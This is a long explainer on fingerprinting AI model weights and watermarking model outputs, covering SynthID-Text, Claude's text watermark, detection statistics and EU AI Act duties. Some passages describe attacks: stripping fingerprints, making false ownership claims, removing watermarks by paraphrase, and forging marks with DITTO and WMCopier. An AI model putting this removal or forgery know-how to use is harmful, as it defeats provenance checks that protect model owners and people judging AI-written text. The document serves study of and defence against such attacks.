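Suppose the firm has ten secret triggers, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 100 chance of matching each one. If the matches are independent, the chance that the model matches exactly four is 210 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁶, where 210 is the number of ways to choose four triggers from ten. With the chances of five or more matches added, the chance of at least four is about two in a million.

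That would be strong evidence against a single model the firm already had reason to suspect. But if the firm screened a million unrelated models, it would expect about two false matches. If it also screened one stolen copy that passed the test, only about one match in three would be genuine. The firm should therefore test any match again with a second set of triggers before accusing anyone.

The firm could also require more matches, but it would then miss more stolen copies. The last column of the table applies if the thief's fine-tuning leaves each trigger with a 50% chance of working.

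| Matches required out of 10 | Expected false matches in a million unrelated models | Chance of catching the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 114 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 62% |
| 6 | 0.0002 | 38% |

Using more triggers helps with both problems. With 100 triggers and a threshold of ten matches, an unrelated model would be wrongly flagged less than once in 10 million tests, and the altered copy would almost certainly be caught.

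All of these figures depend on the triggers matching independently of one another. Language models train on much of the same text and can share mistakes. In the worst case, the ten triggers are so similar that a model matches either all of them or none. An unrelated model would then pass 1 time in 100, or 5,000 times as often as calculated. The 1 in 100 figure also needs checking, because a trigger with only two possible answers could match by chance half the time. The firm should run its triggers on many models it knows are unrelated and count how often several match at once.

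### What the marks survive

In Uchida and colleagues' tests, the 256-bit message survived fine-tuning without errors. It also survived pruning that set the smallest 65% of the weights in the marked layer to zero. Pruning 80% produced only two wrong bits.

Writing a second message over the first did more damage, corrupting between 0.4% and 30.9% of the bits, depending on the layer. Even in the worst case, about 177 of the 256 bits were correct, which is enough to identify the model. An unmarked network would match that many by chance less than once in 100 million tries, provided the owner chose the key before seeing that network.

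Triggers in language models have been less reliable. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on one set of conversations, the success rates of two older methods fell to between 0 and 40%, while the paper's own method stayed at 100%. Hong and colleagues compared SimPrint with five other methods on three models. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-8B, including those for merging, which blends the weights of two models.

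| Change to the model | Instructional Fingerprinting | iSeal | SimPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random pruning at a rate of 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits per weight | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal merging with another model (TIES) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

SimPrint also scored 100% in every other test, but its designers ran the comparison themselves. One competing method, iSeal, scored only 10% on an unaltered Llama3-8B, so some of the low scores may come from how they set up the other methods.

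They didn't test distillation, which is probably the hardest case. A message written into the original's weights doesn't carry over to the student model. The student is also unlikely to learn the response to a secret trigger if that trigger isn't in the training prompts. Dai and colleagues included distillation in their tests of SEAL. On average, 0.95% of the bits were wrong when they had the weights and 1.21% when they used an API. But these averages also cover fine-tuning, quantisation and merging, so the error rate for distillation alone could be higher.

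An honest developer might make most of these changes to a model, but a thief who knows about the mark can choose changes that are more damaging to it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, looked for weaknesses in ten recently proposed schemes and designed attacks to exploit them. The attacks completely defeated identification in all ten, and the models remained useful to customers. The twelve defences against harmful prompts fared similarly.

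SEAL and SimPrint came out after that study. Dai and colleagues report that SEAL works even when attackers know the method and the embedded message. That is encouraging, but outside researchers should try to break it before the firm relies on it.

### False claims and registration

A dishonest accuser may also claim someone else's model. With Uchida and colleagues' method, anyone who has the weights can invent a key that extracts any message from them. If the list is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5), the row (1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the row (−1, −1, −1) gives 0, so the accuser picks the row that gives the bit they want.

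The owner can rule out this trick by registering the mark in advance. In Hong and colleagues' scheme, the owner computes a hash of the message and the secret key, and a trusted service timestamps it before the model's release. The hash reveals neither the message nor the key, but the owner can later use it to show that both existed by that date. Registration also helps if a thief adds a second mark to a stolen model and claims to own it, because the real owner's timestamp will be earlier.

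However, *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates false ownership claims that registration doesn't prevent. The accuser slightly distorts images so that many different classifiers mislabel them in the same way, registers the images as triggers, and waits for someone else to train a model that makes the same mistakes.

The attack worked on classifiers that the researchers had trained separately and on Amazon's Rekognition service, whose design and training data they didn't know. In one test, Rekognition matched 68.4% of the triggers, above the 42.4% a judge would need to call the model stolen. Preparing the triggers took less than 20 minutes, excluding the time to train a few helper models. The accuser could even claim a model better than their own. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes similar false claims against three fingerprinting methods.

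Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several unrelated models and run the accuser's triggers on them. If those models also appear stolen, the triggers can't prove theft. Alternatively, the judge could choose the triggers. A developer can also train a model to resist distorted images, but in Liu and colleagues' test this reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

These experiments used image classifiers, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. The risk probably does, since an accuser could register questions that most language models answer in the same way. A timestamp proves only that the triggers are old, so the firm should include the results of testing them on unrelated models with any accusation.

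### A separate mark for each customer

Uchida and colleagues suggested putting a different mark in each recipient's copy of a model. The firm could write one message into the hospital's copy and another into the cloud copy, then register both. It has to mark each copy before signing and encrypting it, and keep a record of which customer received which message.

The mark identifies the copy but not the person who took it. The thief could be a hospital technician, an outside hacker or someone at the firm who had the file before delivery. To blame the hospital, the firm should be able to show that it deleted its own marked copy, or at least who had access to it.

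Customers can weaken the marks by comparing or combining their copies. If two hospitals have the same model with different marks, they can look for places where their files differ, average the weights, or build a new file from parts of each.

Averaging their copies of the model doesn't necessarily protect two guilty hospitals. Suppose each copy carries a random 256-bit message, written by Uchida and colleagues' method with the same key. The two messages agree on about 128 bits, and the averaged model keeps those. Each of the other 128 bits could match either hospital's message, so each guilty hospital should match about 192 of the 256 bits. An innocent hospital would match about 128 and would almost never get close to 192. Mixing parts of the files or altering only the places where they differ could damage the messages more.

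Guo and colleagues try to hide where the marks are by adding noise to the unmarked parts of each copy. If several customers' marks turn up in a leaked model, the firm can conclude that someone combined their copies. Guo and colleagues assume that customers can't get the original weights, so the firm should never send out an unmarked copy, even for a trial.

### The Mistral leak and evidence in a dispute

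In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Xu, Yue and colleagues report that Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal model the company had shared with early customers, and that an employee of one of those customers had leaked it.

Mensch reportedly also said that the leaked copy had a watermark. Xu, Yue and colleagues' account of the leak doesn't mention one, and Mistral could have recognised its model or identified the customer in other ways. The case therefore confirms that customers' copies leak, but it is poor evidence that watermarks can trace them.

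Xu, Yue and colleagues also describe a dispute over Llama3-V, which its developers had based on another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit. The developers admitted this and withdrew their model after public criticism, but a thief who denied the copying would be harder to deal with.

In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the judge sets the required number of matches before hearing any claim and then runs the test. In a real court, each side would probably bring its own expert, and the experts might disagree about the threshold or whether the matches were independent. The firm's case would be stronger if it had registered the mark before delivery, measured false matches on many unrelated models and let a neutral expert run the test. It should also hold back some triggers for later disputes.

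## Marking the outputs to show which model wrote them

A teacher checking whether a model wrote an essay needs an output watermark, since a mark in the model's weights is usually no help. The software that runs the model adds the watermark by using a secret key to influence which words the model picks. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text contains more of the favored words than chance would explain.

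### Counting favoured tokens

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes a simple method based on a "green list". Before the model generates each token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so no word is always green. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount. If the model is undecided between "big" and "large" and only "large" is green, it will probably pick "large". If the model is almost certain of the next token, the boost makes little difference.

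The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to recreate the lists, counts the green tokens and computes a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens checked, *g* is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens at about the rate γ, so an unmarked text should contain about γ*T* of them. The square root is the standard deviation, so *z* is the number of standard deviations *g* is above γ*T*.

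Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5. An unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. The score *z* is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2, and fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A shorter text with the same 65% share of green tokens gives much weaker evidence. If 39 of 60 tokens are green, *z* is only 2.3, and more than 1 in 100 unmarked texts would score that high.

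The formula assumes that each token is separate evidence. If a text repeats a phrase, the formula would count the same evidence many times, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated sequence only once.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google uses a different method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain that it picks each token by holding a tournament. A small tournament with four candidates and two rounds might complete the sentence "The weather today was cold and" like this:

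1. The software draws four candidates according to the model's own probabilities. The same word can come up twice, so the draw might be "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "wet".
2. The key and the last few tokens give each word a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Say "grey" gets 0 and 1, "overcast" gets 1 and 0, and "wet" gets 1 and 1.
3. The software pairs the candidates at random. In the first round, "overcast" beats one "grey" and "wet" beats the other.
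4. In the second round, "wet" beats "overcast" and becomes the next word. The software breaks any ties at random.

The detector recomputes the scores of every word in a text and averages them. An unmarked text averages about 0.5. A marked text averages higher, because the winner of a match between two different words scores 1 three times out of four (it scores 0 only if both words do). When both candidates are the same word, the winner scores 1 only half the time. This happens often in predictable text, so the mark there is weak.

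Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 tournament rounds. Running them directly would require drawing over a billion candidates for each token, which is impractical, so software can instead calculate the tournament's effect on the probabilities. Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before, because the earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice of tokens.

### Whether the mark changes the probabilities

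The green-list method makes some words more probable than the model originally made them, which can slightly reduce the quality of the text. Researchers call this change in probabilities distortion. SynthID-Text avoids it when each match in its tournament is between exactly two candidate words.

If the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, both candidates in a two-word match are "grey" 36% of the time, and the two differ 48% of the time. Averaged over many keys, each word wins half of the mixed matches, so "grey" wins 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, the same as without the mark. With three candidates per match, "grey" would win only 58.8% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues offer these larger matches as an option for people who want a stronger mark and can accept some loss of quality.

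Even with two competitors, a given key and set of preceding words make one of the options more likely to win. Two answers to the same question therefore tend to be more alike than usual. The same bias would also recur whenever a phrase was repeated, so SynthID-Text can leave a sequence unmarked after its first appearance in an answer.

An older method, Gumbel-max, always gives the same answer to the same prompt if the key doesn't change. *TextSeal*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Sander, Chang and colleagues, restores some variety by switching randomly between two keys.

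### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. Users can't switch the watermark off. The company was responding to a new EU requirement, but it applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region.

Anthropic later extended the mark to older models, and by early December its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Opus 3. The company warns that the mark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes certain sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is.

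Nemecek and colleagues wanted to measure how such a mark affects a model's answers, but they couldn't get unmarked answers from Claude. Instead, they tested the public version of SynthID-Text, in its two-competitor form, on two open models. For each of 500 questions, they generated a marked answer, an unmarked answer from the same random seed and another unmarked answer from a different seed. The difference between the two unmarked answers shows how much ordinary randomness changes the text. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

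| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity of prose from the mark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity of prose from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Marked programs that passed their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed their tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
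| Separation of marked from unmarked code (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The mark had no measurable effect on prose beyond that of changing the seed. On code, it lowered Llama's correctness by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on Gemma's.

Detection was much less impressive. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector missed over 40% of marked prose even at 400 tokens. It could hardly tell marked code from unmarked code, because most of the programs were short and gave the model few free choices. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the mark. In code, the watermark seems less likely to break a program than to go undetected, which is a problem for the provider because it is supposed to make its output detectable.

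The models were small, and a language model judged the prose instead of human readers. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the scores, and a trained detector might do better. Anthropic hasn't disclosed its settings, so Claude's mark could be easier or harder to detect than the marks in these tests.

### Objections and assurances

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) mentions reports of users cancelling their subscriptions, partly because they feared that others would detect their use of AI. Nemecek and colleagues found that a tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

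| Concern | Anthropic's answer | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| The mark makes answers worse | It has no practical effect on quality or content | Anyone can test the public method, but testing Claude requires matched answers from Anthropic |
| It secretly identifies the user | It carries no identifying information | Only an auditor with access to Anthropic's keys and records |
| It is too easy, or impossible, to remove | Light editing probably won't remove it, but a complete rewrite will | Anyone can test the public method, but testing Claude requires its detector |
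| It adds hidden characters or extra tokens | It adds neither | Anyone, by inspecting the text and the token count |

People disagree about whether watermarking lowers output quality partly because they have different methods in mind. Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response* quotes Alexander Cui as saying that quality "does subtly decrease". Cui is head of research at GPTZero, which sells a competing way to detect AI text. His claim is true of green lists, but it is harder to reconcile with a tournament that preserves the model's probabilities. Anthropic's description of its method suggests that it uses the version without distortion. Google found no significant difference in user ratings when it tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, but that test wasn't independent, and Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

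The privacy dispute is harder to settle. The published SynthID-Text method doesn't put a message in the text, but a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could distinguish this arrangement from a single shared key. Anthropic says that nothing in its mark or key reveals the user, which outsiders can't currently verify. An independent auditor could check, but no body yet exists to accredit one.

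### Who can use a detector

*Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (Renascence, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had launched the detection service it had promised. In early December the service still wasn't open to the public. Regulators, police, journalists, independent researchers, educational organisations and some others could apply, as could selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Most people can't check a text for the mark, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. A teacher might get access through a school, but a student accused of cheating would have trouble running the same test.

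Companies have a reason to restrict access to their watermark detectors. With unlimited use of a detector, an attacker could keep editing a marked text until the mark was no longer detected, or keep adjusting an unmarked text until it passed as the model's work.

Researchers have also tried to detect watermarks without the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, 2024) found no strong evidence of one in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied the same kind of test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Researchers prompt the model to write a short phrase and a number, then choose one of four words, such as the names of fruits. In a watermarked model, the key and the preceding tokens determine which words become more likely, so changing the number should shift the choice in a consistent direction,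 whatever the phrase.

The first ten versions of the test found nothing, and experiments on an open model suggested one possible reason. If the software treats the prompt as text it has already processed, it counts a number copied from the prompt as a repeat and doesn't mark the fruit after it. The watermark still works everywhere else.

Desyatirikov therefore gave Claude 40 digits separated by spaces and asked it to write them as a single number, so that it wouldn't copy a sequence from the prompt. Now the share of answers naming Fable's most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. It varied by only 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic listed as marked at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than for others. That broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the planned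 test was inconclusive.

The better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5 as marked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's and without any refusals. But Haiku 4.5, also listed by then, showed no clear change. An unmarked open model had varied by 59 points, so a large shift alone doesn't prove a watermark. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for the Claude results and has asked Anthropic for access to its detector to check.

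### Rewriting, proofreading and translation

How much editing a mark survives depends on where the edits fall. In Dathathri and colleagues' experiments, each token's scores depended on the four tokens before it, so changing one token spoils the evidence from that token and the next four. One change in every 50 tokens would spoil about a tenth of the evidence, while one in every five, evenly spaced, would spoil all of it. Anthropic hasn't said how many preceding tokens Claude's mark uses.

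Few people would edit so methodically, but they can ask another model to paraphrase the text. Cui says the mark generally doesn't survive this. Translation with another tool also removes it. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the quality of the text.

Mixing marked text into a longer human document also hides the watermark, because the unmarked words lower the average score. Sander and colleagues therefore search for marked passages within the document. In their tests, this still worked when the document was ten times as long as the marked part.

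A mark can also end up on work that a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts its own statement and uses Claude to tidy or translate it. Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the text will probably contain too few of its words for the mark to be detected, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. The detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, so a student's essay may be flagged even if all the ideas are the student's own.

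### False positives at scale

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts. If schools use it on a million essays that students wrote themselves, it will flag 10,000 of them.

Whether most flags are correct depends on how many of the essays checked are watermarked. If there are also 10,000 watermarked essays, each about 400 tokens long, a detector that catches 59% of them will flag 5,900. Nearly two thirds of all the flagged essays would then be the students' own work. With 100,000 watermarked essays, that share would fall to about one in seven.

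A school could demand stronger evidence by raising the threshold. A threshold of 4.2 in the green-list example would flag fewer than 20 of the million human essays, but it would also miss many more of the marked ones, especially short ones. Google's released detector has a third category, "uncertain", for texts that fall between two thresholds. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no company that marks its text had published how often its detector makes errors in actual use.

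Software that detects AI text by its style tends to flag non-native English speakers more often. Watermark detectors have an advantage here because they test for a key's pattern, regardless of how polished or simple the writing is. People who rely on AI to polish or translate their English could still be flagged more often than others, because their texts would contain the watermark.

A negative result from a watermark detector proves little. The text may be too short or too heavily edited for the detector to find a mark, or it may come from another company's model, whose mark Anthropic's key can't detect.

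### Forged marks

The simplest forgery needs no technical skill. If the firm's model writes "The vaccine is not dangerous" in a long marked article, a forger can delete "not" and leave most of the mark intact. The detector would correctly report that the model was probably involved, and readers might conclude that it wrote the false claim.

A more capable forger can put the mark on new text without the original key. *DITTO* (2025) describes an attack that trains a student model on marked answers, works out the pattern the student learned and uses it to make another model's text look marked.

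The key is still worth protecting, because anyone who had it could forge marks. If the firm used the same key for the hospital's copy and its cloud service, a hospital technician who extracted it could produce text that seemed to come from the cloud service. Separate keys would prevent that. They would also let the firm identify which of the two had produced a text, so it should tell the hospital that it can do this.

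Image watermarks can also be forged. In *WMCopier* (2025), Dong, Shuai and colleagues trained an image generator on 5,000 watermarked pictures, then used it to copy the watermark onto other pictures, including real photographs. They didn't need to know how the watermark worked. Across four published watermarking methods, detectors accepted an average of 97% of the forgeries, at a threshold meant to wrongly accept at most 5% of unmarked images. The attack also worked on Amazon's watermark, and the researchers reported this to the company.

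If somebody blames the firm for an offensive paragraph, the firm could search its records for the text. Those records would be better evidence than the mark alone, but the firm would have to store its customers' conversations, which the hospital would not accept. The firm could instead use a scheme that lets anyone check a mark with a public key but not create one. Nemecek and colleagues mention such schemes, but SynthID-Text isn't one.

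### Images and signed metadata

An image watermark is a slight change to the picture that software can read as a string of bits. The detector compares those bits with the expected message. For a 40-bit message, Dong and colleagues require at least 26 matching bits to keep false positives below 5%.

Google offers a detection portal for marked images, audio and video. Its *SynthID Detector onboarding form* limits access to working journalists and professional fact-checkers, and directs everyone else to a tool in the Gemini app.

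Companies can also attach a signed record of a file's origin. Anthropic does this for images and other supported files that Claude produces, using an open standard called C2PA. Anyone can check this record, which is not true of the text watermark. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* checks files in the web browser without uploading them.

The note is harder to forge than a watermark because forging it would require the company's private signing key. But it is much easier to lose, since taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can remove it. A watermark may survive these changes because it is part of the picture.

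### Traces in models trained on marked text

An output watermark may help the firm show that somebody trained another model on its model's answers, because the student model can learn the pattern that the key creates in the text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) called this "radioactivity". The watermark doesn't keep the firm's weights secret.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains how to use a green list to test whether a model was trained on marked text. The owner feeds marked text to the suspect model, records the model's most likely next token at each point, and counts how many of these tokens are green. A model that wasn't trained on marked text should pick green tokens at the usual rate, while one that was should pick more. The owner has to leave out repeated phrases, since any model might copy a green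 token from earlier in the text.

Sander and colleagues tried this kind of test on a small model trained on about 2,000 marked solutions to maths problems. They detected all three watermarks they tried, including SynthID-Text. For Meta's own method, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. Training on marked solutions raised the model's score on a maths test from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, compared with 75.5% for training on unmarked solutions. A distiller would therefore have no obvious reason to suspect a mark.

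The experiment made detection easier than it would be in most real cases. The student had trained only on marked solutions, and the researchers tested it on those same solutions. They could also see its prediction at every token, which is easy if the suspect company publishes its weights but may be impossible through an API. *Watermark Basins* (2026) presents a test that needs only text sampled from the suspect model. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers copying in which the student learns from the scores a model gives to answers and never sees the model's text. The mark still passed to the student and remained detectable after further training.

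A positive test would show that the suspect model had probably learned from marked text, but not how its developer obtained the text. People post a great deal of Claude's writing online, so a company that collects web pages for training could pick up the mark without opening a fraudulent account. The firm would have a stronger case if it ran the test on answers it had sent only to suspected accounts, then on similar answers that nobody outside the firm had seen, and compared the results.

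## How consistently the protections are applied

The best evidence on how consistently companies apply the four protections is about output marks, because anyone can download an AI-generated picture and check it for a mark, while a customer can't see whether a company encrypts its weights. EU law also requires far more AI companies to mark their outputs than to test their models or secure their weights.

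### What EU law requires

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a system for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read. Businesses that use such a system must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Correcting spelling and grammar doesn't count as reviewing it, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). The rules took effect on 2 August 2026 and also cover companies based outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

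Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. A July amendment, listed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, granted this extension. It didn't postpone the other transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The extension ended two days before Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) appeared, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems.

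The marking duty falls on whoever provides the finished system, which may not be the company that made the model. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that a company building an app on someone else's API normally counts as the provider of that app. If a travel agency builds a chatbot on the invented firm's API, the agency probably has to mark the chatbot's answers. It can rely on a watermark that the firm adds while the model picks each token, but it can't easily add that kind of watermark itself. Open-source systems are not exempt from the duty.

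The Act requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity from developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *AI Act Documents*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, reproduces a statement by a related code's drafters, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

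The invented firm probably isn't one of them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token of training text. With 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The firm would have to train on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. It may therefore have to mark its outputs but have no duty under the systemic-risk rules to encrypt its weights. Laws on patient data or medical software could still affect the hospital's copy.

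### What companies can sign or follow voluntarily

The EU has two voluntary codes of practice that help companies show they comply with these duties. The European Commission published the code on marking in June 2026. Providers that sign it agree to use several layers of marks, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). They can point to the code when a regulator asks how they comply, but the Commission says companies using other methods will have to show that those methods are adequate. It says different national authorities will assess those methods case by case.

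The other code, from July 2025, covers general-purpose models. Zacherl (2025) reproduces its text on an unofficial website, *Code of Practice*. Signatories that develop systemic-risk models commit to evaluating them, protecting them against theft and reporting to the EU's AI Office. The security terms also cover buildings and insiders, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may also influence what people expect of frontier developers outside the EU.

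Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable, but it could excuse many developers if qualified evaluators are scarce.

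Government security agencies have also published voluntary guidance. In April 2024, the NSA and its partners recommended keeping encryption keys in a hardware security module. They also recommended storing a hash and an encrypted copy of every release, with the keys in a different place from the copies. They advised adversarial testing after any change to a model, and audits and penetration tests by outside experts before launch. Under this guidance, the hospital should also require the firm to supply a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system and how.

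The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, though the government wants it to help create a global standard. Its terms on weights are looser than the NSA's. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) summarises the code as saying that developers should give confidential weights "proportionate" protection, which leaves them to decide whether that means encryption, a TEE or only a good password policy.

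The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is far stricter. A developer would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, inside "weight enclaves" that run only tested and signed code and physically limit how fast data can leave. The AI chips would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the host computer or tampered with the hardware.

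Today's chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a CPU TEE for some of their protection, and that vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The researchers don't expect every developer to meet the standard now. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, so this first draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs.

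| Document | Date | Status | Main protections covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | In force August 2026; older systems December 2026 | Law | Output marks and visible labels |
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | In force August 2025 | Law, for a few developers | Adversarial testing and security of the model |
| EU code on marking | June 2026 | Voluntary | Output marks and visible labels |
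| EU code for general-purpose models | July 2025 | Voluntary | Evaluation by outsiders, security of the model |
| NSA and partners' guidance | April 2024 | Advice | Encryption at rest, adversarial testing, outside audits |
| UK code | January 2025 | Voluntary | "Proportionate" protection of weights |
| SL5 draft | March 2026 | Preliminary draft from a non-profit | Isolated networks, hardware protection of weights |

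### How many image generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image generators in 2025, before the marking duty applied, choosing them from Google search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They asked each system for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then ran detection tools on the files and read each provider's documentation.

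Machine-readable marks were found in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). The rate was much higher for companies that used their own models than for others.

| Type of system | Systems tested | With a machine-readable mark | Of those, marked only some pictures | With any visible mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| App using another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
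| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| App that doesn't say whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 5 | 9 |

Visible marks were rarer. Nine systems (18%) had one, but five of those let users remove it, for example by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The other four (8%) reliably put a visible label on deepfakes. All nine put the same mark on every picture, so none had a special label for deepfakes. Some of the large companies refused the Trump prompt instead.

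The 38% figure includes five systems that marked only some of their pictures, and without them it falls to 28%. Another six used only metadata, which a screenshot removes. But the figure counts systems rather than pictures. ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney all marked their output, so the share of AI pictures that carried a mark when they left the generator was probably well above 38%. The researchers could also have missed marks that a company neither documented nor made publicly detectable.

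Watermarks often disappeared when one company built on another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs provide watermarking software with some of their widely used image models. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that software's watermark in six systems whose providers didn't mention it, so those providers may not have known it was there. Many other apps built on the two companies' models had no detectable watermark.

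Outsiders can't run a similar study for text, because they can't detect the marks without the companies' help. Nemecek and colleagues add that a company has good reason to switch its watermark off for predictable text such as code, where marking every token can cause errors. No company discloses whether it does this or how much of its output is affected. A company could therefore say it marks text by default while a programmer who uses its model all day gets almost no marked output.

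### Who has signed the marking code

About 190 organisations had signed the code on marking by the end of July 2026. A list from the European Commission (2026) had 266 names by 18 November. Of those 266, 103 had signed the section for providers, which covers machine-readable marks. The section on visible labels had 219 signatories, so 56 organisations had signed both.

These numbers are weak evidence of how much AI output carries a mark. Companies can sign the providers' section even if they have no legal duty to mark anything, for example because they sell detection tools. The signatories of that section include Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council as well as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

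The November list of providers also overlaps very little with the systems in the 2025 study. Excluding the ten systems on Hugging Face, where it's unclear who counts as the provider, only 4 of the remaining 40 came from companies on the list: ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat. All four already had machine-readable marks in 2025, but none had visible ones. Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI also marked their images but weren't on the list.

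Four systems are too few to prove much, but the code seems to have attracted companies that were already marking their pictures. Most of the apps without marks come from small companies that haven't signed. The law still applies to those companies, though regulators may struggle to enforce it. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted only 3 of the 40 providers as based in the EU, or 4 including one their table places in Cyprus.

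Social media companies add labels of their own. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, according to Hamit. That total combines labels from creators with automatic detection. Nobody can tell how complete the labelling is without knowing how many AI videos went unlabelled.

### How many organisations use TEEs

In July 2025, the research company IDC surveyed 600 IT leaders about confidential computing. Bues (2025) reports the results in *Unlocking the Future of Data Security*. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, sponsored the paper.

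| Stage | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| In production | 18.3% |
| Piloting or testing | 56.7% |
| Planning to deploy within two years | 18.7% |
| No plans | 6.3% |

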